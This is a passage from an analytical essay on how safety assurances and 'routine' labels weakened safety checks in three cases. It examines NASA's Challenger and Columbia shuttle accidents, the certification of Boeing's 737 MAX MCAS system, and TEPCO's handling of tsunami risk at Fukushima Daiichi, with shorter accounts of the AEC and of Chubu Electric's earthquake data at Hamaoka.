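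A trend analysis might also have found the cause of the ring damage. NASA had doubled the pressure in a leak test of these joints, and the test sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, recalled hearing at a 1985 review that higher pressure would reduce damage to the rings in another type of booster joint. By then NASA had used the higher pressure on four joints of that type, and the rings in all four had burned.

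Few people at headquarters had the job of noticing such things. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's safety offices lost staff while the number of flights rose, apparently, the commission thought, because of a belief that "routine" flights would need less safety work. The commission considered this a mistake because more flights meant more faults to track.

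Reagan's speech cannot explain all of the decline, some of which began earlier. NASA set up a panel in 1974 to identify hazards to shuttle crews, and expected it to work through the "design, development and flight test phases". The panel had met 24 times by 1978, but by 1980 it had effectively ceased to exist, a year before the first shuttle flew. However, the idea that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine was older than the official label. When President Richard Nixon approved the programme in 1972, he promised that it would revolutionise transport into space "by routinizing it".

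### From Challenger to Columbia

The Challenger accident removed one motive for the label, because in August 1986 Reagan stopped the shuttle from launching commercial satellites. The accident also brought back numerical risk estimates. In its *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), the National Research Council called the shuttle "still a developmental vehicle" and urged NASA to build on its largely qualitative methods. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a new study for the Galileo launch gave a median risk of 1 in 78 for the shuttle. A fuller study in 1995 gave a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230.

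Both results were close to what working engineers had told Feynman. Outside consultants did the studies, using methods that the nuclear industry had since improved, and they could learn from an accident. By then, a figure near 1 in 100 no longer contradicted what most people believed about the shuttle, so NASA had much less to lose by asking for an estimate.

Safety staffing did not recover in the same way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA created a new safety office at headquarters, but the safety offices at its field centres still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, giving up tens of thousands of government inspection points and losing much of its own safety expertise. Three years later, a review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify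 greater risk.

In the early 1990s, NASA commissioned a study of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on its return to Earth. It found that 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors could concentrate on those. It also found that insulation falling from the fuel tank could hit the tiles. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. In January 2003 a piece of foam from the tank struck Columbia's left wing during launch, breaking a heat-resistant panel on its front edge. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The study had given NASA a good risk estimate years earlier, but protecting the crew depended on someone acting on it.

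When the board began its investigation, NASA told it that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board concluded that this assurance about process "did not reflect reality". It listed "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes of the accident. The "operational" label was meant to help sell commercial launches, but it was still in use more than 16 years after those launches ended.

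### Budget and flight-rate pressure

The board listed the label alongside years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and shifting priorities, and did not rank them. Tight budgets alone could explain many of the cuts in safety staff. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that NASA reduced the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s, and a programme losing that many people would probably have lost safety staff even without the label.

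Before Challenger, the flight schedule mattered at least as much. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1989. It had once expected to prepare a returned shuttle for its next flight in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 this took an average of 67 days. Feynman thought that engineers could not keep up with this schedule under the original safety criteria, and that officials therefore found reasonable-sounding arguments for relaxing them. The schedule would have had this effect even if everyone had still called the shuttle experimental.

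Schedule pressure explains the 1983 reporting change less well. Fewer reports saved some staff time, but a shortage of time alone would not have given managers a reason to think that news of safety trends was no longer useful, whereas the label did. The label is less helpful in explaining why Marshall lost safety staff, because the Rogers Commission inferred the motive and did not quote anyone who had made the cuts.

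The two explanations are also hard to separate because NASA's public promises created much of the pressure. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights, and then had to fly often to keep that promise. But the promise was about price and frequency rather than safety, so NASA's engineers would have faced the same schedule if the agency had been completely frank about the danger while still promising 24 flights a year.

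## How hazards were classified in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA's managers relaxed their checks on the shuttle because they had come to think of it as a vehicle in routine service. For airliners, the link between a label and the amount of checking is part of the rules. Before a new airliner can carry passengers in the United States, its manufacturer has to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it is safe. The manufacturer's engineers list the ways each system could fail and judge how bad each failure would be. This hazard classification determines how rare the failure must be and how much analysis it needs. The categories are roughly as follows:

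| Category | Typical result of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to fly reliably, or serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

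Each hazard category above "major" makes the limit on a failure's probability 100 times stricter. No single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a designer may have to add a second sensor or some other safeguard. The category also depends on how quickly the engineers expect pilots to react, because a fault that one crew corrects in seconds may kill a slower crew.

The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees, called authorized representatives, approve documents on its behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure".

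Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's conclusions and choice of documents. But the report quotes at length from emails and records that Boeing's staff wrote years before the crashes, and Boeing used some of the same records in its own defence.

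### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to Airbus, which was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737, which dates from 1967. Because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. When the nose was already pointing steeply upwards, engines in this position tended to push it up further. That could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose their lift. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column also offered the pilot less resistance than the rules demanded.

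Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it turned to software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) read a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilot corrected it. On 29 October 2018 this happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. It happened four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

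The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely, which showed that a crew could survive the fault if they recognised it.

Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the control column.

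### The promise about simulators

When pilots move to a new version of an aircraft they already fly, the FAA sets their extra training at one of five levels. Level A can mean reading a bulletin, Level B can mean a course on a computer, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Simulator time is expensive for airlines, and one of Boeing's main goals was for pilots of the older 737 to need no more than Level B training to fly the MAX.

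Boeing promised that 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the MAX years before the FAA decided what training to require. In a contract of December 2011, it agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million for Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. In July 2014, Boeing announced in a press release that pilots of the previous 737 "will not require a simulator course to transition to the 737 MAX". The FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which does not require a simulator, in August 2016 and estimated that the course would take about two hours.

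The press release was about training, so it was not quite a public safety assurance. But it implied that the MAX flew so much like the older 737 that two hours at a computer would prepare a pilot for the differences. Evidence that pilots needed practice with a new feature would have contradicted that implication. The cost of such a contradiction was an invented number in the economic model of testing, but here a contract set part of it in advance.

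The goal of avoiding simulator training also influenced which safety features Boeing was willing to add. In 2013 an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, a calculated speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Boeing had installed it on its 787, but managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. In March 2014 a senior employee worried that some proposed alerts would also lead to simulator training. "We told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B training," the employee wrote, and warned of "very severe consequences" for the programme.

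### What Boeing called MCAS

By 2013 MCAS itself threatened the training goal. On 4 May the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues. One was whether an autopilot change required by MCAS would push training above Level B.

Later that month, the employees who complained about the cost of new "buzzwords" proposed dropping the name MCAS and calling the function "revised speed trim". Speed trim was an older 737 system that also moved the stabilizer automatically. The team decided to keep the name inside the company but planned to describe the function to everyone else as "an addition to Speed Trim", according to a summary of 7 June. The team intended to present it to European regulators in the same way. One of Boeing's authorized representatives agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA the reason for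 it.

Boeing later pointed out that the team had rejected the proposal to drop the name. The committee accepted Boeing's claim that it had not hidden MCAS from the FAA, and agreed that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. How prominently Boeing had presented MCAS remained in dispute.

The way Boeing presented MCAS probably affected how closely the FAA examined it. After the crashes, an international panel of aviation regulators found that Boeing's information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments. The panel thought that FAA staff who understood the whole function would probably have demanded an issue paper, a document used to examine an unusual feature. That paper might have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls. The certification of the MAX involved 88 issue papers, none of them specifically about MCAS. However, the panel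 had the benefit of hindsight, and the FAA's engineers might have missed the danger even with an issue paper.

### The four-second assumption

The hazard rating depended on how fast pilots would react if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The regulators' panel found no studies supporting the guidance.

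In the autumn of 2012, Boeing had two of its test pilots try the failure in a simulator during a tight, high-speed turn. One reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds, could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed, and found the outcome "catastrophic".

On 1 November an engineer asked the two pilots by email whether crews who knew about MCAS would react fast enough for a "hazardous" rating. The engineer also asked whether they should "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise the failure in time. Boeing settled on "hazardous" for the tight turn and the lower rating of "major" for normal flight. Neither rating led Boeing to make MCAS compare the two sensors.

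A hypothetical example shows how heavily the rating relied on pilots reacting quickly. If a sensor wrongly triggered MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in 100 reacted too slowly, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophe. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could be too slow. If one pilot in 10,000 were that slow, a test of two pilots would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including at least one. The 2012 result was therefore a strong reason to test more pilots, although a sample of two gives little evidence of how common slow reactions are.

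In Boeing's defence, airline pilots do not normally fly such turns, and the original MCAS was meant to operate only in extreme conditions and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. But in March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Boeing later told the FAA that it had not redone its analysis of MCAS failures after this change.

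The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure, in which a faulty sensor sets off several alarms at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with MCAS and these alarms together.

Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document. At least four authorized representatives had access to it, but Boeing found no record of sending any version to the FAA, and was not required to. Teal and the MAX's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, told the committee's staff that they had not known of the result while running the programme. Teal had also not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. The information existed but did not reach the people who approved the design, so they could not have suppressed it.

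Other engineers came close to identifying the cause of the later crashes. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA stands for angle of attack). In June 2016 MCAS worked against a test pilot's corrections during a flight, and an engineer asked if this was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," but noted that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the aircraft out of balance. Participants at a meeting on 22 June decided that no redesign was necessary because other systems would also respond to a faulty sensor and the effect of MCAS was small compared with theirs.

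In the passages the committee quotes from these discussions, nobody mentions training, Southwest or anything Boeing had said in public. The passages suggest a technical misjudgement by people who trusted pilots to deal with the problem.

### Removing MCAS from the pilots' manual

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA to ask if Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training materials. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

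Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later defended the removal by saying that manuals should give pilots only the information they need to fly. This reasonable principle might have justified leaving out a function that acted only in extreme manoeuvres, but it is much harder to justify leaving out one that could repeatedly push the nose down soon after take-off.

The removal also weakened the basis for the hazard rating. In internal documents, Boeing rated the failure in the tight turn as hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway". In a runaway, the stabilizer's motor keeps turning when it should stop. 737 pilots already knew how to handle this, and Boeing expected them to treat a false activation of MCAS the same way. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in separate bursts, while several alarms distracted the pilots. A crew that had never heard of MCAS was less likely to recognize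 this as a runaway.

Boeing told at least one airline about MCAS, giving Southwest two slides on it in July 2014. Pilots' unions at Southwest and American Airlines say their members first learned of it after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing kept defending the training promise to airlines. Forkner persuaded one foreign carrier not to use simulator training for its MAX pilots. In December 2017 he wrote to a colleague that talking airlines out of simulator training saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

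### What Boeing knew after the first crash

Boeing's first bulletin to pilots after the Lion Air crash did not name MCAS. The company described it in a message to airlines on 10 November 2018, after they asked about it. Later that month Boeing issued the press release calling the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal safety review had already found that MCAS posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign it. Muilenburg edited and approved the release, which also highlighted parts of an Indonesian report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance.

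Boeing failed to tell the public what it knew, but this case does not show that its assurance discouraged research. The company had studied the danger, labeled it as serious and started work on a repair. The assurance did not stop this work, but it may have led other people to underestimate the danger while the MAX kept flying.

Boeing's later position on training fits the feedback loop more closely. In a January 2019 letter, Boeing told the FAA that pilots could learn about the revised MCAS through Level A training, the lowest level, and that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA warned that the changes might not qualify for Level A. Offering simulator training would have been hard to reconcile with both the November press release and the company's promises to airlines since 2011, so the letter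 cannot show which of them influenced Boeing's position. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

### The SEC orders and the criminal case

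In September 2022 the SEC issued orders against Boeing and Muilenburg over the November press release and Muilenburg's claim, after the second crash, that nothing had slipped through certification. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that both had known of the safety issue when they gave the November assurance, but it charged them only with negligence, so it did not have to prove scienter (knowledge or recklessness). Boeing's penalty was about the same as the minimum it would have owed Southwest on the airline's firm orders if the FAA had required simulator training.

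In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what it had told the FAA before the crashes. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had made deceptive statements about MCAS to the FAA group responsible for training requirements. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to avoid a trial. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in March 2022.

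In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that he dismissed the case in November 2025 at the prosecutors' request, although he disagreed with them. Boeing's 2021 admission is good evidence that its staff misled the people who set training requirements, but a company that wants to avoid a trial has reasons to accept the prosecutors' account, and the jury in Forkner's case was not persuaded.

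### Public assurance, sales contract or race with Airbus

Boeing put new engines on an old design because of competition with Airbus, and that is why the MAX needed MCAS. Even without Boeing's promise on training, competition would have given the company a reason to keep training short, because airlines would pay less for an aircraft that needed simulator time. Forkner noted in 2015 that some customers had no simulators to use. The promise made the problem worse because Boeing gave it before finishing the design, so any new feature that pilots might need to practise put it at risk.

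The timing best supports the Southwest contract as an influence, because Boeing signed it before the simulator test, the naming plan and the removal of MCAS from the manual. The July 2014 press release came too late to influence the test or the naming plan, but it could have influenced the removal.

Boeing's staff wanted to call MCAS an addition to speed trim so that they could avoid costs, extra certification work and training, as they wrote in the 2013 meeting record. The strongest evidence that a promise affected safety decisions is the March 2014 email, in which an employee cited what Boeing had told its customers as a reason to worry about new alerts. Unlike TEPCO's admission after Fukushima, this email was written at the time of the decision. But it concerned other alerts, not MCAS, and the promise was about training.

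Boeing's other choices give some idea of what it would have done without its promise that MAX pilots would need no simulator training. It made no such promise about its tanker, whose MCAS had more safeguards, though the military customer may simply have demanded them. But Boeing could be slow to fix a fault even when the promise was not at stake. In August 2017 it discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the alert and did not tell the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, although repairing an alert that pilots already expected to have would not obviously have required simulator training.

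None of the documents quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure shows anyone choosing a hazard category for MCAS because of the training promise, or because Boeing had called the aircraft safe. In November 2012 an engineer asked test pilots whether the rating should be "catastrophic", and their answer would be the most useful missing document. If they replied that airline crews would react faster, the rating was probably an honest mistake. If they mentioned that a higher rating would bring more training, the promise had influenced the classification as well as the system's name.

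## Safety measures refused at Japanese reactors because they would admit danger

Boeing's programme managers approved MCAS without knowing that a test pilot had lost control of the aircraft in a simulator, but TEPCO's managers knew about the danger to Fukushima Daiichi. In 2008 they had a calculation showing that a tsunami could flood the plant, and they discussed what a sea wall would cost. When the tsunami came more than two and a half years later, they had built no wall and taken none of the cheaper precautions.

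TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) gives an unusually frank account of why the company refused safety measures. Critics had dismissed TEPCO's first report on the accident, published in June 2012, as self-justification, so the company set up a task force to look for causes inside the organisation. The task force put much of the blame on "former nuclear power management", meaning the president and nuclear directors before a reorganisation that same month. Their successors stood to gain from a candid account of other people's mistakes, so the plan's claims about motives need support from other sources.

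### Why an improvement would look like a confession

In 1992 the Japanese government asked reactor operators to prepare for severe accidents, which go beyond what a reactor's designers planned for and can damage its core. Between 1994 and 2002 TEPCO added vents to its reactors' containment vessels and arranged for neighbouring reactors to share emergency generators. Then it stopped, believing that nothing new had come to light and that its reactors compared well with foreign ones. The measures it had taken dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. TEPCO's reactor safety staff expected earthquakes, floods and other outside events to be more dangerous, but the company did nothing notable about them in the next ten years.

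In its interim version, TEPCO had written that admitting a need for more safety measures would make it hard to call its plants "completely safe". In the final version, three months later, it changed this to "sufficiently safe". Both are the company's own translations from Japanese, so the change may mean little. But an operator that has promised only sufficient safety can add a vent and say the plant is now safer still, without contradicting itself as it would if it had promised complete safety.

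TEPCO's plant designers expected local towns and regulators to demand excessive measures if the company admitted needing any tsunami defences. A sea wall also takes years to build, so an operator that admits needing one has to defend running the reactor until the wall is finished.

The fear of lawsuits went back to a suit by residents near the Ikata plant, in western Japan, to cancel its government permit. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1992, but said that courts should judge such permits by current scientific knowledge. A new rule on severe accidents could therefore become evidence against an old reactor. The Federation of Electric Power Companies, an industry body that included TEPCO, strongly opposed the government's idea of making severe-accident measures compulsory. TEPCO lists the effect on lawsuits as one reason. The federation also feared costs out of proportion to the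 benefit, and saw no need to tell society about the risks.

A compulsory rule could have let a company improve its plants despite having assured the public that they were safe, because it could say that the government had insisted. The permit lawsuits made this option less attractive, since the rule itself would have suggested that the old plants fell short.

In July 2012, before TEPCO's task force began work, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament had similarly concluded that TEPCO resisted new rules through the federation because the rules would interfere with running the plants and weaken its position in possible lawsuits. The commission could legally demand documents and had no stake in TEPCO's change of leadership, so the company's own confession is not the only evidence that it was concerned about lawsuits.

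The government's own inquiry, which reported the same month, put more weight on sincere belief. It said that the utilities and the government had both been captive to a "safety myth", the idea that a severe accident could not happen in Japan, and so could not see the danger as real. This differs from TEPCO's explanation, because managers who truly believed the myth would have had no awkward explanation to dread. TEPCO's task force accepted both explanations, and listed a "desire to believe that safety was adequate" among the causes. People who had spent years reassuring visitors may well have only half believed the myth.

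### Warnings from France, Taiwan and India

TEPCO's task force identified three foreign incidents that should have prompted more work, including a storm that flooded the Le Blayais plant in France in December 1999. The plant's flood walls were designed for the highest tide but not for the force of the waves, and they collapsed. Water entered three buildings and the plant lost power. TEPCO looked into the cause and confirmed that Japanese designs allowed for the worst conceivable tides and tsunamis, but it did not ask what would happen if water got into its own plants anyway. It later gave three reasons for not doing more: further measures would cost money, they would create extra work, and admitting that an event could exceed the design might lead to a long shutdown or the loss of a permit.

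In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost its outside power supply, and then its emergency generators failed to start. Japanese regulators asked TEPCO to investigate. The company replied that its inspections and maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely, and the regulators accepted this. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded the seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. Because the rest of the plant escaped damage, the event received the lowest international rating, and TEPCO did not formally evaluate it, though the company did start a long-term review of how to make pumps and motors watertight.

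In the first two cases, TEPCO asked whether the same cause could arise in Japan and found a reason why it could not. It would have had far more trouble giving a reassuring answer if it had asked how its reactors would cope with a loss of power or cooling water from any cause. But TEPCO's screening procedure focused on causes, so an engineer following it would have missed that question even without any fear of admitting danger. TEPCO also knew from its own experience that water could disable a generator, because seawater from a corroded pipe had disabled one at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991 and the reactor had stayed shut for two months.

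A fourth missed warning doesn't fit the theory. After the attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. The required steps closely resembled what workers at Fukushima had to improvise in 2011, such as pumping in water from fire engines and powering instruments with spare batteries. TEPCO's staff visited American plants without noticing the new measures, and overlooked published reports that mentioned them. Some of the details were secret. In 2009, after an American request about aircraft impacts, TEPCO's manager for reactor safety took questions to the Japanese regulator, which a company avoiding bad news would be unlikely to do, but he got no information.

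### The 15.7-metre estimate

TEPCO originally designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a Chilean earthquake had reached nearby in 1960. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new assessment method, which gave a height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres. TEPCO accepted the result, raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight. TEPCO could therefore admit that a plant needed better protection, at least when the work was modest and the figure came from an outside body.

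In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters announced that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded a large tsunami. TEPCO saw that this would raise the design height and decided to take the matter up through the engineering society, which began work on a probabilistic method in 2003. Because there was little data on past waves, the method relied partly on a vote among experts, and its results depended heavily on who voted.

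In 2006 a trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what tsunamis of increasing height would do to one reactor at Fukushima, and what might protect it. Nobody took the ideas seriously at the time, because the society's 2002 method seemed cautious enough. The task force later thought some of the ideas were still useful.

The estimate came from a review of older plants against new earthquake guidelines. Between March and July 2008, TEPCO modelled the waves from an 1896 earthquake further north as if their source were off Fukushima, as the government's 2002 opinion suggested it should. The highest result was 15.7 metres, while the four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

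In June and July 2008, TEPCO discussed how reliable the 15.7-metre estimate was, what a wall would cost (several tens of billions of yen) and how it would affect the surrounding area. According to the government's inquiry, staff took the estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, who decided that the engineering society should examine it first. TEPCO commissioned the study in June 2009, almost a year later. In August 2010 the employee coordinating the work worried that waiting for the society would take too long, so TEPCO formed a group to plan defences in the meantime. TEPCO told the regulator about the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

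TEPCO gives two reasons for consulting the society. Managers thought an in-house calculation was a weak basis for such expensive work. They also thought the public would understand an announcement better if the figure came from an academic body's methods. The second reason shows that they considered how the public would receive the estimate when they decided how to handle it. On its own, though, it suggests that the company was preparing to announce a danger rather than hide it.

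TEPCO's silence in the meantime is harder to excuse because it had recently seen the consequences of withholding a risk from residents. In 2003 it had told the regulator, but not local residents, that seven undersea faults near its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant might be active. An earthquake on one of them damaged the plant in 2007 and left residents deeply mistrustful. That December TEPCO strengthened the role of an official whose job was to present the residents' point of view. The official attended the June 2008 discussion of the tsunami estimate, but TEPCO still announced nothing. The task force blamed the managers' fear that news of an uncertain risk would alarm the towns and reduce the time TEPCO's reactors could run.

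The fear of having to give a difficult explanation may have discouraged the cheapest safety measures most. TEPCO's engineers assumed that only a perfect defence would satisfy the towns and regulators, so they considered a wall that would keep out all the water. They gave little thought to watertight battery rooms or backup power, which might have limited the disaster and which TEPCO could have installed much sooner. Fitting watertight doors would have meant admitting that water might reach them.

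### Cost, running time and weak engineering

TEPCO drew its explanation as a diagram of about twenty linked causes, which it called a "negative spiral". Managers assumed that safety was already established and made their main goal the capacity factor, the share of its possible output that a plant actually produces. Even an expensive repair paid for itself if it kept reactors running, so TEPCO bought repairs from manufacturers, and its own engineers lost skill. They then found it harder to argue technical points with regulators or explain the remaining risks to the public, so they avoided the subject, and nobody challenged the assumption that safety was established. Only three of the causes concern the difficulty of explaining risks, but TEPCO evidently thought them important, since it later appointed specialist risk communicators.

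The fear of lost output alone explains much of the reluctance to raise problems that could stop a reactor, whatever TEPCO had said about safety. In the 1970s, cracks in reactor pipes led to such long shutdowns that TEPCO's plants produced about 19 per cent of their possible output in one year. TEPCO cites repeated stoppages of this kind as one reason its staff later concealed faults. The concealment came out in 2002, and by April 2003 all the company's reactors were idle for inspections.

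Cost explains other omissions. At its newer reactors TEPCO put emergency power equipment in separate places, so that one fire or flood was less likely to disable all of it. It did not do the same at its older reactors because staff thought the work would be enormously expensive and saw no suitable space. Other safety work failed because there were too few people to do it. In the late 1990s, engineers at Fukushima Daiichi drafted plans to protect against fires and floods inside the plant, but could not carry them out. A reorganisation after the 2002 scandal then broke up the group that oversaw reactor safety there. The remaining staff had no reliable way to calculate the probability of a large flood, so they struggled to justify spending money to protect against one.

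These explanations account less well for TEPCO's decision to keep the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate from the public, since secrecy saved nothing on construction and required no engineering skill. TEPCO stayed silent because it expected people to react badly, perhaps by insisting on a shutdown. Its past assurances probably made that reaction more likely. A town that has been told tsunamis pose no risk has reason to wonder what else the company got wrong, so it may be less willing to accept a revised estimate and a plan than a town that has always been told of some risk.

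### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the tsunami. Shareholders sued former executives in 2012, demanding that they compensate the company. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion, for failing to prepare properly (Fortune, 2022). Criminal courts acquitted three of the four, and The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* noted that this conflicted with the civil ruling.

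In 2025 the executives won both cases. On 5 March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and his former colleague Ichiro Takekuro, according to *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. The third defendant had died. On 6 June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13-trillion-yen award. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), the court found that the tsunami had not been foreseeable and that the data the executives had at the time gave them no sense of urgency. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that by this logic nobody could ever be liable, because scientists still can't predict tsunamis. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reported that the plaintiffs planned to appeal.

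The 2025 rulings support an innocent explanation of TEPCO's actions in 2008. If the estimate was too uncertain to act on, it was reasonable to ask experts to check it. But the estimate stayed uncertain partly because TEPCO took a year to commission the check, and the society had not finished it when the tsunami struck. If the law excuses people because the warnings they had were doubtful, they have little reason to hurry the work that would resolve the doubt. The law may excuse a firm that never ran a test in the same way.

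In a case brought by evacuees, the Supreme Court found in June 2022 that a seawall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real earthquake was far larger. That weakens the case against the managers who didn't build the wall, but it is less relevant to those who never considered watertight rooms.

### An American study that stayed unpublished

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, faced a similar problem in the 1960s. In 1957 it had published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study. Reactors had grown much larger, and the new estimate for the worst accident was as many as 45,000 deaths.

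The AEC did not publish the update. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to Congress that the damage would be no less than in the 1957 study and could be substantially more, but he gave no figures. The AEC released the working papers in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power used the freedom of information law to press for them.

Officials had a legitimate reason for caution, because the analysts assumed that the safety systems failed and could not say how likely that was. A reader might have mistaken a remote possibility for a forecast. But the 1957 study had the same weakness, and the AEC published it when Congress was considering whether to limit the industry's liability for accidents. The alarming numbers were useful then because they showed why companies wanted protection.

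The AEC withheld a frightening estimate from the public but, unlike TEPCO in 2008, still required new safety equipment. From 1966, pressed by its advisers, it demanded better emergency cooling for large reactors.

### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

A more recent case involves Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant southwest of Tokyo. The plant lies in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and it has been shut since 2011. To restart two of its reactors, Chubu had to show the regulator how strongly the ground might shake, which determines how strong the equipment has to be.

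Chubu said that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves at random and used the one closest to their average. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026) reports that from about 2012 its staff instead generated set after set of 20 until one gave a wave close to what they wanted. After the regulator asked for a harsher assumption about a nearby fault in 2018, they chose the wave first, then picked 19 others to make it look average. The contractor had more than 1,000 simulated waves to choose from, and sometimes nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

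A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the second method was worse. If wave strength varies around the true average with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the average of 20 random waves will typically be within about 2 per cent of the truth. Someone who generates 50 such sets and keeps the mildest can expect a result about 5 per cent too low. Someone who picks the weakest 20 of the same 1,000 waves can get a result about 24 per cent too low. Real waves also differ in frequency, which gives a dishonest analyst even more room to skew the result.

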